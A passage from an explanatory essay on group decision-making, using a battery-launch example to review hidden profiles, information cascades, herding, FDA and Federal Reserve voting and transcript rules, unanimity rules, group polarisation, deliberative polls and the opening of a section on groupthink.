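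Lightle and colleagues' groups always succeeded with complete information, while most of Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's readers failed, probably because Lightle's fixed payments left people no room to discount facts they didn't like. A launch decision has no such payments, so bringing notes would probably help more with forgetting than with discounting. Sorting the facts may help with both. According to *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people working on hidden profiles were more likely to identify the best option if they listed all the information and organised it by option.

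### Disagreement before the discussion

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups find the hidden profile. In one version of their experiment, they gave two members of each group facts that favoured B and gave the other two members facts that favoured C. Only 12% of those groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups in which every member's facts favoured B. But people who read conflicting facts don't always form conflicting opinions. According to a later count that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite, at most 15 of the 57 groups had the pattern of opinions that Stasser and Titus intended.

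Schulz-Hardt and colleagues dealt with this by asking people for their opinions before forming the groups. Participants had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others had four strengths and six weaknesses each. But each member's sheet listed three strengths and three weaknesses for the best pilot, and four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others.

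| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had read all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group that agreed mentioned no facts, because its members compared preferences, found that they matched, and stopped.

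Having a member who favoured the right pilot clearly helped, although she had no more information than the others. She kept the group talking about him, which brought out facts in his favour that her colleagues knew. The evidence that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong is weaker. The difference between 26% and 7% only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p*-value 0.044), and three quarters of the groups with such disagreement still failed. The experimenters also couldn't assign opinions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. It made no difference to the success rate whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three held different opinions.

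The members in this experiment believed the views they argued for, unlike a devil's advocate, who argues a case because someone told her to. A chair can't create sincere disagreement on demand, but she can find out whether there is any by collecting written views before the meeting. If all three managers write "launch", they start out unanimous, like the groups that succeeded 7% of the time.

### How artificial the task is

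Researchers build hidden profiles deliberately, so their experiments measure how groups cope when facts are distributed this way, not how often that happens in real organisations. If the engineer's private facts had supported the same choice as the shared ones, the group could have missed them all and still chosen well. In real decisions, facts also differ in importance, and one overheating battery might matter more than all the orders put together.

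Other features of the experiments could make groups look worse or better than they are. Participants are often students who don't know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups a crime to solve and found that groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence. When the critical clues were not given to everyone, groups in which at least two members knew each other did better, because they pooled what they knew. Established teams may therefore cope better with hidden profiles than the standard results suggest. But Toma and Butera, in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, point out that members of real groups often have reasons to compete. A service manager who wants the production manager's job may keep a useful fact to himself, but participants in the classic task have no reason to do so.

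Managers can bring notes to a meeting, look things up and meet again next week. Lightle and colleagues accept that managers usually have their information with them, but argue that forgetting in the laboratory represents the limits on what people can process and express in a real meeting. That is plausible, but the groups in their experiment did perfectly once they had their notes.

There is less field evidence, and it is less direct. In Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's meta-analysis, the correlation between sharing and performance drops to 0.21 for objective measures, such as profitability, market growth or the score in a computer simulation. That figure comes from eight studies, only two of which looked at unshared facts. The other six measured general openness, which researchers often assess by asking team members afterwards how freely they shared information. People on a successful team may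 remember their discussions as more open than they were.

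## Speaking order, public records and voting rules

A member who remembers her evidence correctly and has no reason to fear punishment may still not report it. She has heard what others said before her and knows that people will judge what she says.

### How a cascade starts

Suppose the nine people at the battery company give their views one at a time, and each says only "ready" or "not ready". Beforehand, the two answers are equally likely to be correct. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three, and everyone wants to be right.

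The first speaker says what her evidence suggests. If the second speaker's evidence agrees, he says the same. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and leave him with even odds, in which case we assume he says what his own evidence suggests.

Suppose the first two speakers both said "ready". The third speaker can infer that both had favourable evidence. Each piece doubles the odds that the battery is ready, so the odds are now 4 to 1. If her own evidence is unfavourable, it halves them to 2 to 1. "Ready" still has a 67% chance of being right, so she should say "ready" too.

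The fourth speaker realises that the third would have said "ready" whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He and everyone after him face the same choice she did. This pattern is called an *information cascade*, and it arises here without anyone being timid or foolish.

To see how often a cascade goes wrong, take the speakers in pairs:

- With probability 4/9, both have correct evidence and start a correct cascade.
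- With probability 1/9, both have misleading evidence and start a wrong one.
- With probability 4/9, they disagree, the odds return to even, and the next pair starts afresh.

Correct cascades are therefore four times as common as wrong ones, so a long sequence of speakers settles on the wrong answer one time in five. The majority of nine speakers in sequence is right about 79.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for nine independent votes under Condorcet's theorem. Adding speakers to the sequence hardly helps, because the majority's accuracy never rises above 80%.

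If the first eight people all say "ready", the chair may be more impressed than the evidence warrants. Eight independent judgements would make the odds 256 to 1 that the battery is ready, but in a cascade only the first two carry any information, so the odds are still 4 to 1. Fairly modest good evidence should therefore break the cascade. If the engineer speaks ninth, and her test data is right nine times in ten, an unfavourable result makes it 9 to 4 that the battery isn't ready. She should then contradict all eight colleagues, provided she realises how little their agreement means.

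The cascade also depends on speakers giving their conclusions but not their evidence. If each person described what she had seen, the ninth speaker could weigh nine pieces of evidence instead of three. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three decades of this research and concludes that watching others can help people pool information efficiently, but can also mislead them or stop them learning anything further.

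Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, and the other with two dark balls and one light. A die roll picked one of the urns. Each subject privately saw one ball drawn from it, then guessed aloud which urn the die had picked. As in the example above, each ball points to the right urn two times in three. Subjects earned money for a correct guess but not for agreeing with others. Cascades still formed in roughly seven out of ten rounds in which the early guesses made one possible.

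Anderson and Holt used short sequences. In experiments with longer ones, cascades tended to collapse soon after they formed, because some people relied on their own evidence when, according to the theory, they should have followed the people before them. When a cascade reversed, it usually switched from the wrong answer to the right one. This is encouraging for markets, where thousands of people act in turn, but a meeting of nine people will probably end before a wrong cascade reverses.

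### Agreeing to protect a reputation

In a cascade, the third speaker says "ready" because she has come to believe it. A speaker might also say "ready" while believing the opposite, for fear of looking incompetent if she disagreed and was wrong. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled this second motive in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990).

Their argument turns on an assumption about competent people, which is that they tend to see the same evidence and so make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers assess the battery. An outside observer, such as a director, thinks each is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Competent reviewers all get the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while incompetent ones are in effect tossing a coin. Once the director learns whether the battery was ready, he can work out how likely it is that the second reviewer is competent:

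| The second reviewer was | She agreed with the first | She disagreed with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

Agreeing with the first reviewer makes her look more competent whether or not she is right. If they are both wrong, the mistake harms her reputation little, because even competent people were sometimes wrong about this battery. If she disagrees and is wrong, either she or the first reviewer must be incompetent, and she looks like the more likely one because he was right. On these figures, a reviewer who cares only about looking competent should contradict the first reviewer only if she is at least about 88% sure that he is wrong.

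The example assumes that the director takes both reports at face value. If he suspected the second reviewer of copying, he would give her less credit for agreeing. The result also disappears if competent people's errors are independent, because then the first reviewer's report gives him no evidence about the second reviewer's competence. But shared errors seem common enough in practice.

The two motives call for different remedies. If the third speaker follows her colleagues because she thinks they know something, showing her their evidence may be enough. That won't help if she already thinks they're wrong and agrees anyway. She then needs a way to give her view before she hears theirs, or to give it anonymously, as in the Delphi method, which collects written judgements in rounds.

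### Who should speak first

One traditional rule is that the most junior person speaks first. In capital cases, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, gave their opinions starting with the least senior, so that junior judges wouldn't defer to senior ones. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen examined the idea in *Information Aggregation in Debate* (2001), using a model of experts who care about seeming well informed. They found that having the least expert person speak first isn't always best.

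Something similar is true even if nobody cares about reputation. Suppose the engineer and two colleagues vote aloud in turn, and the majority decides. Each colleague's evidence is right two times in three, and each person votes for whichever option looks more likely to be right when their turn comes.

| How often the engineer's evidence is right | Group is right if she votes first | Group is right if she votes last |
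|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 77.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 84.4% |

When the engineer votes first, both colleagues copy her and their own evidence goes to waste. That is a loss if she is only slightly better informed than they are, because two colleagues who agree are a better guide than she is. But if she is right 90% of the time, her colleagues *should* defer to her, and they can only do so if they have heard her. Voting last, she sometimes finds that the other two have already agreed on the wrong answer and she can't outvote them. (A chair who listened to everyone and then weighed their views by expertise would avoid the problem.)

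The case for speaking late is stronger for leaders than for experts, because rank is a poor guide to who knows more about the battery. Leaders can also crowd out other people just by talking. Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick studied this in three experiments, reported in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013). They prompted some team leaders to feel powerful. Those leaders dominated the conversation, and their teams communicated less openly and performed worse.

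The effect depended on the other members going along with it. It appeared only when the person who felt powerful was also the formal leader. It also disappeared when the experimenters reminded leaders that everyone on the team might have something to contribute. Such a reminder is unusually easy to give, but one that works on temporary leaders for an hour may do less for a chief executive who has run the company for ten years.

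### Votes on new drugs

The best field evidence on speaking order comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drug and medical-device applications. A committee usually spends a day on the data and then votes on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Until 2007, members voted aloud one after another, each giving their reasons. Since then, they have voted at the same time, and nobody sees the votes or hears the reasons until voting closes. The FDA made the change to prevent later voters from following earlier ones, and its guidance cited economic research on herding.

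*Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes the committees' new vote as public, like the old one, but simultaneous and visual instead of oral. A member must therefore still answer to outsiders for her vote, but she can't match it to her colleagues' votes.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of transcripts from 563 committee meetings held between 1999 and 2016, found that committees were unanimous on about 45% of questions under sequential voting and 26% under simultaneous voting. The cascade model would predict this difference, and Newham and Midjord's *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* estimates herding more directly. They fitted a model to more than 10,000 votes and concluded that around half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. They estimated that 9% of sequential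 votes were actually herd votes. On a panel of twelve, that is about one vote per question, which is enough to turn an eleven-to-one result into a unanimous one.

The transcripts also suggest that discussions before the vote covered a wider range of topics once voting was simultaneous. Speaking time became more equal, and members directed more of their questions to each other. *Incentivizing Information Exchange* attributes these changes to the fact that members could no longer learn from earlier votes before casting their own. An expert on heart disease who didn't understand the kidney data could previously wait for the kidney specialist to vote and explain her reasons, but under simultaneous voting he had to ask her during the discussion.

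In the study's statistical analysis, this broader discussion accounts for most of the fall in unanimity. After controlling for it, the direct effect of the voting procedure falls by more than half and is no longer distinguishable from zero. I don't think this rules out herding, though, because controversial drugs probably produce both wide-ranging discussions and split votes, which would make discussion look more influential than it is.

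The recommendations also seem to have improved. The study counts a recommendation as an error if the FDA later withdrew the drug or gave it a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label. By this measure, a smaller share of recommendations were errors after the switch. Committees also recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so the drop in errors wasn't simply due to greater caution.

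This is rare evidence linking a voting rule to how decisions turned out, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed around the same time. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA new powers over the safety of drugs already on sale, which could have altered how often it issued warnings. The measure also misses the opposite error, a committee turning down a drug that would have helped people.

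Simultaneous voting does not change the order in which members speak before the vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines an FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005, where seating determined speaking order. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, under both sequential and simultaneous voting. If they had simply copied earlier speakers, they would have tended to join the majority. But the analysis includes only split votes, so it leaves out any meeting where copying produced a unanimous vote. It shows that speaking order is related to votes but does not establish why.

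Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* describes how Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, later proposed moving away from what he called "gladiator votes" and putting more emphasis on discussion. A yes-or-no vote hides a lot of nuance, but if members ask each other more questions because they are about to vote without seeing anyone else's answer, dropping the vote might make the discussion worse.

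### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve changed what outsiders could see of a committee, whereas the FDA changed what committee members could see of each other. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates, brings together the Fed's governors and the presidents of its regional banks. Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 they learned that the staff had transcribed the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay.

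Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress against this. He argued that members needed to be able to try out half-formed ideas and would stick to bland statements if they expected the public to read what they said.

In principle, publication could have two opposite effects. A member who knows that outsiders will read her words may prepare better, which economists call the *discipline effect*. She may also avoid saying anything that might look foolish later, for example by agreeing with the chairman. This is the *conformity effect*, and it resembles the behaviour of Scharfstein and Stein's second reviewer.

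Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, looked for conformity by using records of the deliberations to identify when members voiced disagreement with the chairman's proposed interest rate, even if they later voted for it. Members became less likely to voice disagreement after 1993. The Fed also began announcing its rate changes in February 1994, which may have given members another reason to appear united.

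Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both effects. They measured what each member talked about using software that sorts the words in a transcript into topics. They compared newer members with experienced ones to separate the effect of publication from other changes in the 1990s. Newer members have less established reputations, so an audience should affect them more.

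The two effects showed up in different parts of the meeting. When the committee reviewed the state of the economy, the newer members covered more topics and cited more figures than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. They had evidently prepared more. When the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth and kept closer to the topics that Greenspan raised.

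To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much others later took up the topics a member raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the discipline effect was stronger. But this doesn't show that decisions improved, because a well-prepared member may shape the committee's discussion without voicing a doubt about the chairman's plan, and nobody has a reliable list of which interest-rate decisions were right.

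Formal votes reveal even less about what members think. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes persistent disagreement among policymakers, much of it about how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down. Few of them vote against the decision, partly, according to the article, because the chair is unusually powerful. Members who dissent also appear to lose influence at later meetings.

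Publication may also move debate out of the meeting. If members settle their differences by telephone the day before, the transcript will record a harmonious meeting, and people who weren't on the call will miss the arguments. One way to avoid this is to separate exploring the options from making the decision. In a 2014 review for the Bank of England, Kevin Warsh recommended that transcripts of the meeting at which its rate-setters decide be published after eight years, and that their earlier deliberations stay private. Hays, in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, reports that Meade expects Warsh to seek more open debate at the Fed as well.

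### Why a unanimity rule can backfire

If the battery company launches only when all nine people vote for it, a bad launch could become more likely, even though the rule looks like the safest available because anyone with a serious doubt can stop the launch. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a unanimity rule can have this effect on juries, and their reasoning also applies here.

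Suppose the nine vote secretly, without talking first, and think launching an unready battery would be exactly as bad as blocking a ready one. Like the juror who considered only a four-to-four split, a member with unfavourable evidence can ask when her vote would matter. Under a unanimity rule, it matters only if the other eight all vote to launch. But if all eight have favourable evidence, hers is probably misleading, so she should vote to launch too.

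If everyone followed this reasoning all the way, they would all vote to launch whatever their evidence, and eight votes in favour would mean nothing. The equilibrium lies in between. Members with favourable evidence always vote to launch, and those with unfavourable evidence do so with some probability *s*. If the battery is ready, each member votes to launch with probability (2 + *s*)/3, and if it isn't, with probability (1 + 2*s*)/3. Unfavourable evidence halves the odds that the battery is ready. For a member who has it to be willing to vote either way, eight votes in favour must exactly double them again:

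((2 + *s*)/(1 + 2*s*))^8 = 2

This gives *s* ≈ 0.77, so a member with unfavourable evidence votes to launch about three times in four. The results are:

| Rule and behaviour | Launches an unready battery | Blocks a ready battery |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, everyone votes on her own evidence | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Unanimity, everyone votes on her own evidence | 0.005% | 97.4% |
| Unanimity, everyone votes strategically | 22.4% | 51.2% |

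When voters are strategic, unanimity makes both kinds of error more likely than majority rule does. As the group grows, the chance of launching an unready battery approaches 25% under unanimity and zero under majority rule.

The middle row shows why members might vote this way even with the best intentions. If they all voted on their own evidence, the company would almost never launch anything.

Real people do some of this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six faced a similar problem, and under unanimity a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own evidence pointed to innocence. Yet the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory. Under unanimity, one person who votes on her own evidence of innocence can block a conviction.

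The more basic objection is that juries talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the model, and identifies conditions under which members do best by voting sincerely. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. If the nine people compare their evidence first, the engineer doesn't have to guess what eight votes in favour would imply, because she has already heard the reasons for them.

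This reply works best when members want the same thing and know it. Suppose the engineer suspects that the production manager would launch at almost any level of risk. The manager may play down a worrying fact to win the engineer's vote, and the engineer may exaggerate one because she expects him to discount it. Theorists have shown that when members are unsure of each other's preferences, a unanimity rule always gives someone a reason to mislead the rest, while other rules at least sometimes allow everyone to be honest.

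Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested how communication affects group decisions in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). They varied whether group members had common or conflicting interests, and whether a decision needed a simple majority, two thirds or unanimity. When members couldn't communicate, the rules led to clearly different decisions, much as theory predicts. When they could exchange messages freely, the differences between the rules shrank and groups made better decisions under all of them. Members mostly told the truth about their evidence, even when their interests conflicted.

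The participants in that experiment had no careers to protect and could send messages at no cost. In a later experiment that made communication costly, people communicated less under most rules, and the differences between the rules returned. Communication stayed high only when the group had to agree unanimously. A company where someone who raises a doubt may lose a promotion is more like the second experiment, so its choice of voting rule probably still matters.

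## Group polarisation: why like-minded groups become more extreme

Suppose the people at the battery company talk openly before they vote, and most of them already favour launching. They will probably finish the discussion more in favour than they started. This is called *group polarisation*. After discussion, a group's average view moves further in the direction it already leaned.

The name is a little misleading, as Sunstein points out in *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000), because it suggests a group breaking into two camps. Members usually end up closer together. Suppose six managers each score the launch from 0 (certainly delay) to 10 (certainly launch). Discussion could change their scores in several ways:

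| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 7 |
| After, if everyone conforms to the average | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 |
| After, if the group splits into camps | 4, 4, 5, 9, 10, 10 | 7 |
| After, if the group polarises | 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 |

Only group polarisation moves the average of the members' views. "More extreme" here means further along whatever scale the researchers used, so a group that correctly believes a battery is sound also polarises when it becomes more certain of this.

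These scores are private views. A group's joint decision can also move further in the direction the group already leaned, which some researchers call a *choice shift*. Private views and the joint decision usually shift together, but not always. If the launch needs a unanimous vote and the manager at 9 won't give way, the others may agree to launch while their private scores stay the same.

### From the risky shift to group polarisation

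In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked groups of male management students a series of questions about risk, such as how likely it had to be that a company would prove financially sound before they would take a chance on it. Discussion led to riskier decisions in 12 of the 13 groups, and members' private opinions shifted as well. Other researchers soon repeated the result, which became known as the *risky shift*.

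It looked as though groups were simply more reckless than individuals. But some questions reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to marry, or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Stoner's own data held a clue. The biggest shifts came on questions where members already favoured a lot of risk, and the answers that started near the middle hardly moved. Discussion seemed to amplify whatever lean a group began with. (What a group says and what it does can still differ. According to Sunstein, burglars become more cautious when they discuss a crime together, but take more risks when they commit one together.)

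Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the idea beyond risk in 1969. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles, they found that groups were likely to polarise when the subject mattered to the members. Asch's subjects may have conformed instead because few people care about the length of a line. Later researchers found polarisation in several countries and on many subjects. After discussion, French citizens became more critical of American economic aid, and groups of moderately feminist women became more feminist. Groups polarise even on obscure questions of fact.

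### Why discussion moves the average

One explanation is that members hear new arguments, mostly for the side they already favour. A group that leans towards launching probably knows more arguments for launching than against. Suppose three managers each know two reasons to launch and one reason to delay, and all nine reasons are different. Each arrives with one more reason to launch than to delay. If they honestly tell each other everything they know, each leaves with six reasons to launch and three to delay, a difference of three.

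Sometimes one side's arguments are also easier to make. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries that set damages in dollars. The juries systematically awarded more than their median juror had chosen beforehand. In 27% of cases, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any juror had chosen (Sunstein, 2002, *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*). Schkade and colleagues attribute the higher awards to an advantage that people have when arguing for a larger sum rather than a smaller one.

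The main rival explanation is social comparison. People like to think they hold an admirable position, and they like others to think so too. A manager who thinks of herself as bold may give the launch a 7, discover that 7 is the average, and move to 8. To do this, she needs to know her colleagues' scores but not their reasons. In a 1967 experiment that Sunstein cites, people who learned the others' positions without any discussion became more willing to take risks, but the shift was about half as large as the one discussion produced. Even this smaller shift may not be due to concern for image, because people can also infer something about what a colleague knows from his position.

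The two explanations make opposite predictions about a group split between opposing sides. The gap should widen if people mostly compare themselves with their own side, but narrow if they respond to arguments, since each side hears reasons it hadn't considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments on such groups, with 455 undergraduates. The gap narrowed a great deal, while ordinary group polarisation appeared but was small by comparison. The narrowing was weaker on popular topics, where people had presumably heard most of the arguments already.

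That result favours persuasive arguments as the explanation, but it didn't end the dispute. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone are enough to cause the shift. Two critics had held that comparison motivates the shift and arguments make it easier. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the evidence for both explanations in a 1986 meta-analysis. Sunstein, who cites that review among others, considers both explanations well supported.

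People also shift when they repeat old arguments, so new arguments can't explain the whole shift. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each member of a group spoke about an issue and how often she heard others speak about it. Members who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups where people repeated each other's arguments. This may help explain why, in hidden profiles, discussion strengthened members' support for the worse option although they mostly heard facts they already knew. The production manager may become surer simply by mentioning the strong orders four times.

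Agreement can also make people more confident. In experiments that Robert Baron and colleagues published in 1996, people's views became more extreme merely because they learned that others shared them.

On the *social-identity account*, people conform to the member they see as most typical of the group rather than to the group's average. A member is more typical the less she differs from her own group and the more she differs from outsiders, so who is typical depends partly on which outsiders the group has in mind. One way to measure this is to divide her average difference from the outsiders by her average difference from her colleagues.

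Suppose five people in the production department score the launch 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and they know that the test laboratory gives it a 4. The person at 7 is 3 points from the laboratory and on average 1.5 from her colleagues, a ratio of 2. The person at 8 is 4 points from the laboratory and on average 1.75 from her colleagues, a ratio of 2.3. This is the highest ratio of the five, which makes her the most typical member of the group, so the department drifts towards 8, away from the laboratory's score. If the laboratory's score were 10, the most typical person would be the one at 6, and the department would drift towards 6.

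Sunstein thinks this account raises many questions and works best where people can easily tell who belongs to which group. But he reports that groups with a strong shared identity, such as members of a political party, are more likely to shift and tend to shift further. If a company's production and testing departments see each other as rivals, each department's own meetings might therefore polarise more.

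Sunstein also suggests that people on their own may state a milder view than they hold, for fear of seeming extreme, and say what they think once others support them. If so, some of what looks like polarisation is an increase in candour. He knows of no direct test of this explanation.

### The Colorado experiment

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie studied how like-minded people discuss politics. They brought together 63 Colorado citizens in groups, some from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Every group discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and global warming. The researchers compared people's views before and after the discussion, including views given anonymously.

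The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. The division between the two cities grew significantly, although people from one city never argued with people from the other. Opinions within the groups became significantly less diverse. Both changes also showed up in the anonymous statements, so people weren't just agreeing aloud to avoid conflict.

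The loss of diversity could matter as much as the shift. Members who have come to share a view through discussion will tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct. The next meeting also starts from a more one-sided position. Sunstein expects the largest shifts in groups that meet regularly without hearing from anyone who disagrees, as many management teams do.

The experiment was small, though. Members of a group influence one another, so the number of groups matters more than the number of people, and even with six people per group there would have been only about ten groups. Both cities are in the same American state. There were also no mixed groups, so the experiment can't separate the effect of like-mindedness from that of discussion itself. Schkade and colleagues still think the findings are very likely to recur in real deliberation unless organisers introduce safeguards.

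The experiment also couldn't show that anyone's judgement got worse, because nobody can mark an opinion on civil unions as correct, and moving further in one direction isn't always a mistake.

### When it is rational to become more certain

Suppose six people at the battery company start with even odds that the battery is ready. Each then runs a separate test, and each result favours "ready" by 2 to 1. Each person is now 67% sure. When they meet and compare results, the odds multiply:

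2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 to 1

All six should leave the meeting 98% sure. Someone who saw only their opinions before and after would call this extreme group polarisation, but a member who stayed at 67% would be ignoring most of the evidence.

Now suppose that nobody ran a test, and all six are 67% sure because they read the same report. Their agreement adds no evidence, so they should still be 67% sure after the meeting. If they treat their six opinions as independent evidence, they will be 98% sure of something that has a one in three chance of being false.

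What matters is whether the evidence was independent. Many groups will be somewhere in between:

| Independent sources behind the six opinions | How sure the group should be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 6 | 98% |

The chair can find out roughly where the group stands by asking each person what her confidence is based on. If four people cite the same test summary, they count as one source.

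Even six separate tests can mislead if the company invited people because of their results. Suppose 15 people tested the battery, and nine results were unfavourable by 2 to 1 while six were favourable by 2 to 1. All 15 results together make it 8 to 1 that the battery isn't ready. If only the six people with good results attend the meeting, they will be 98% sure that it is ready, even though they combine their results correctly. Like-minded groups often form this way, since people choose whom to work with and managers choose whom to invite.

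This defence of polarisation also works only for questions of fact. If six people each feel that a 1% risk of fire is probably acceptable, they have no test results to multiply. They might still learn from each other's reasons, but the arithmetic doesn't show that they should become surer. The issues in the Colorado experiment involved values as well as facts, so the arithmetic can justify at most part of the shift.

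### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin has found a much more encouraging pattern in *deliberative polls*, in which organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss the issues with balanced information, and survey them again. Fishkin ran the first in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026). Even *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999), which calls polarisation the conventional result of group deliberation, accepts that Fishkin's groups don't polarise systematically.

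*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions without receiving the briefing or joining the discussions.

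The organisers tried to remove the conditions that might make groups polarise. They assigned people at random to groups of about 13, so most participants met people they disagreed with. The briefing gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal, and moderators tried to cover the arguments on both sides without revealing their own views. The groups also put questions to panels of experts who disagreed. The groups took no vote or show of hands, and participants gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires.

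Republicans and Democrats had been sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals beforehand. The parties moved closer on 22 of these, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of the changes as statistically significant. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the US legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%, largely because of the cost.

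Participants who had started at the ends of the scale moved inwards on all 26 proposals. The limits of the scale could explain some of this, because someone who starts at 0 or 10 can only stay put or move inwards. But these participants moved significantly further than people in the control group who had also started at the ends, so the limits can't explain all of it.

These results contradict the Colorado findings less than they seem to, because "polarisation" means something different in each. America in One Room measured the gap between two parties, whereas group polarisation is a shift in the average view of everyone in the discussion, further in the direction it already leaned. That shift can happen even while the gap between the parties shrinks. The table gives average support on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as the midpoint. The last column only approximates the whole group's average,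 because it weights the parties equally and leaves out independents.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 5.7 → 7.4 |
| Savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.8 → 2.4 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.8 → 4.5 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 | 5.6 → 3.9 |

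The gap between the parties shrank on all four proposals. But on the trade agreement and the bond, the combined average moved further in the direction it already leaned, so the whole group polarised by the usual definition. On the other two, the average crossed the midpoint, which is the opposite of polarisation. This fits Sunstein's remark that these groups don't polarise *systematically*, but they don't reliably avoid it either.

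It is also unclear which part of the design made the difference. Information alone probably didn't, because Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all. Mixed membership probably matters by itself, since the 455 undergraduates' views moved closer together when experimenters put opposing sides in the same group.

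America in One Room combined balanced briefings, moderators, expert panels and confidential questionnaires, so it can't separate their effects. That would have required, for example, some like-minded groups with the same briefings and moderators. Meeting in person may not be essential. Chris Anderson, whom Bzdek quotes, says Fishkin found that an online platform had the same effect, but Anderson's company builds tools for this kind of discussion, so he isn't a neutral source. Some of the event's effects also faded afterwards.

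The simplest lesson for the battery company is to invite people who doubt the launch. But Sunstein notes that low-status members often say little in mixed groups, and that people who would otherwise stay silent may speak up among others like themselves. Junior test engineers might therefore do better to meet on their own first and then take their conclusions to the launch meeting. Meeting separately will probably make them surer that the battery isn't ready, so the managers should ask them how many separate tests their confidence is based on.

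## Groupthink, stress and time pressure

Groups can polarise even when all their members are trying to get the answer right. The psychologist Irving Janis focused more on groups whose members care too much about agreeing, a pattern he named *groupthink* in 1971. The idea is well known but has had little testing. Turner and Pratkanis note in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998) that the word had entered a Webster's dictionary by 1975, and they estimate that researchers had carried out fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink by 1998.

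### Janis's causal chain

Janis wanted to explain how able and experienced people could approve plans that soon looked absurd. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out his explanation as a causal chain:

1. The group is cohesive, meaning that its members like each other or badly want to belong. It also has other weaknesses. It may be cut off from outside experts, lack a proper method for comparing options, or have a leader who pushes a favourite plan. It may also be under stress and see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.
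2. Members start to seek agreement for its own sake.
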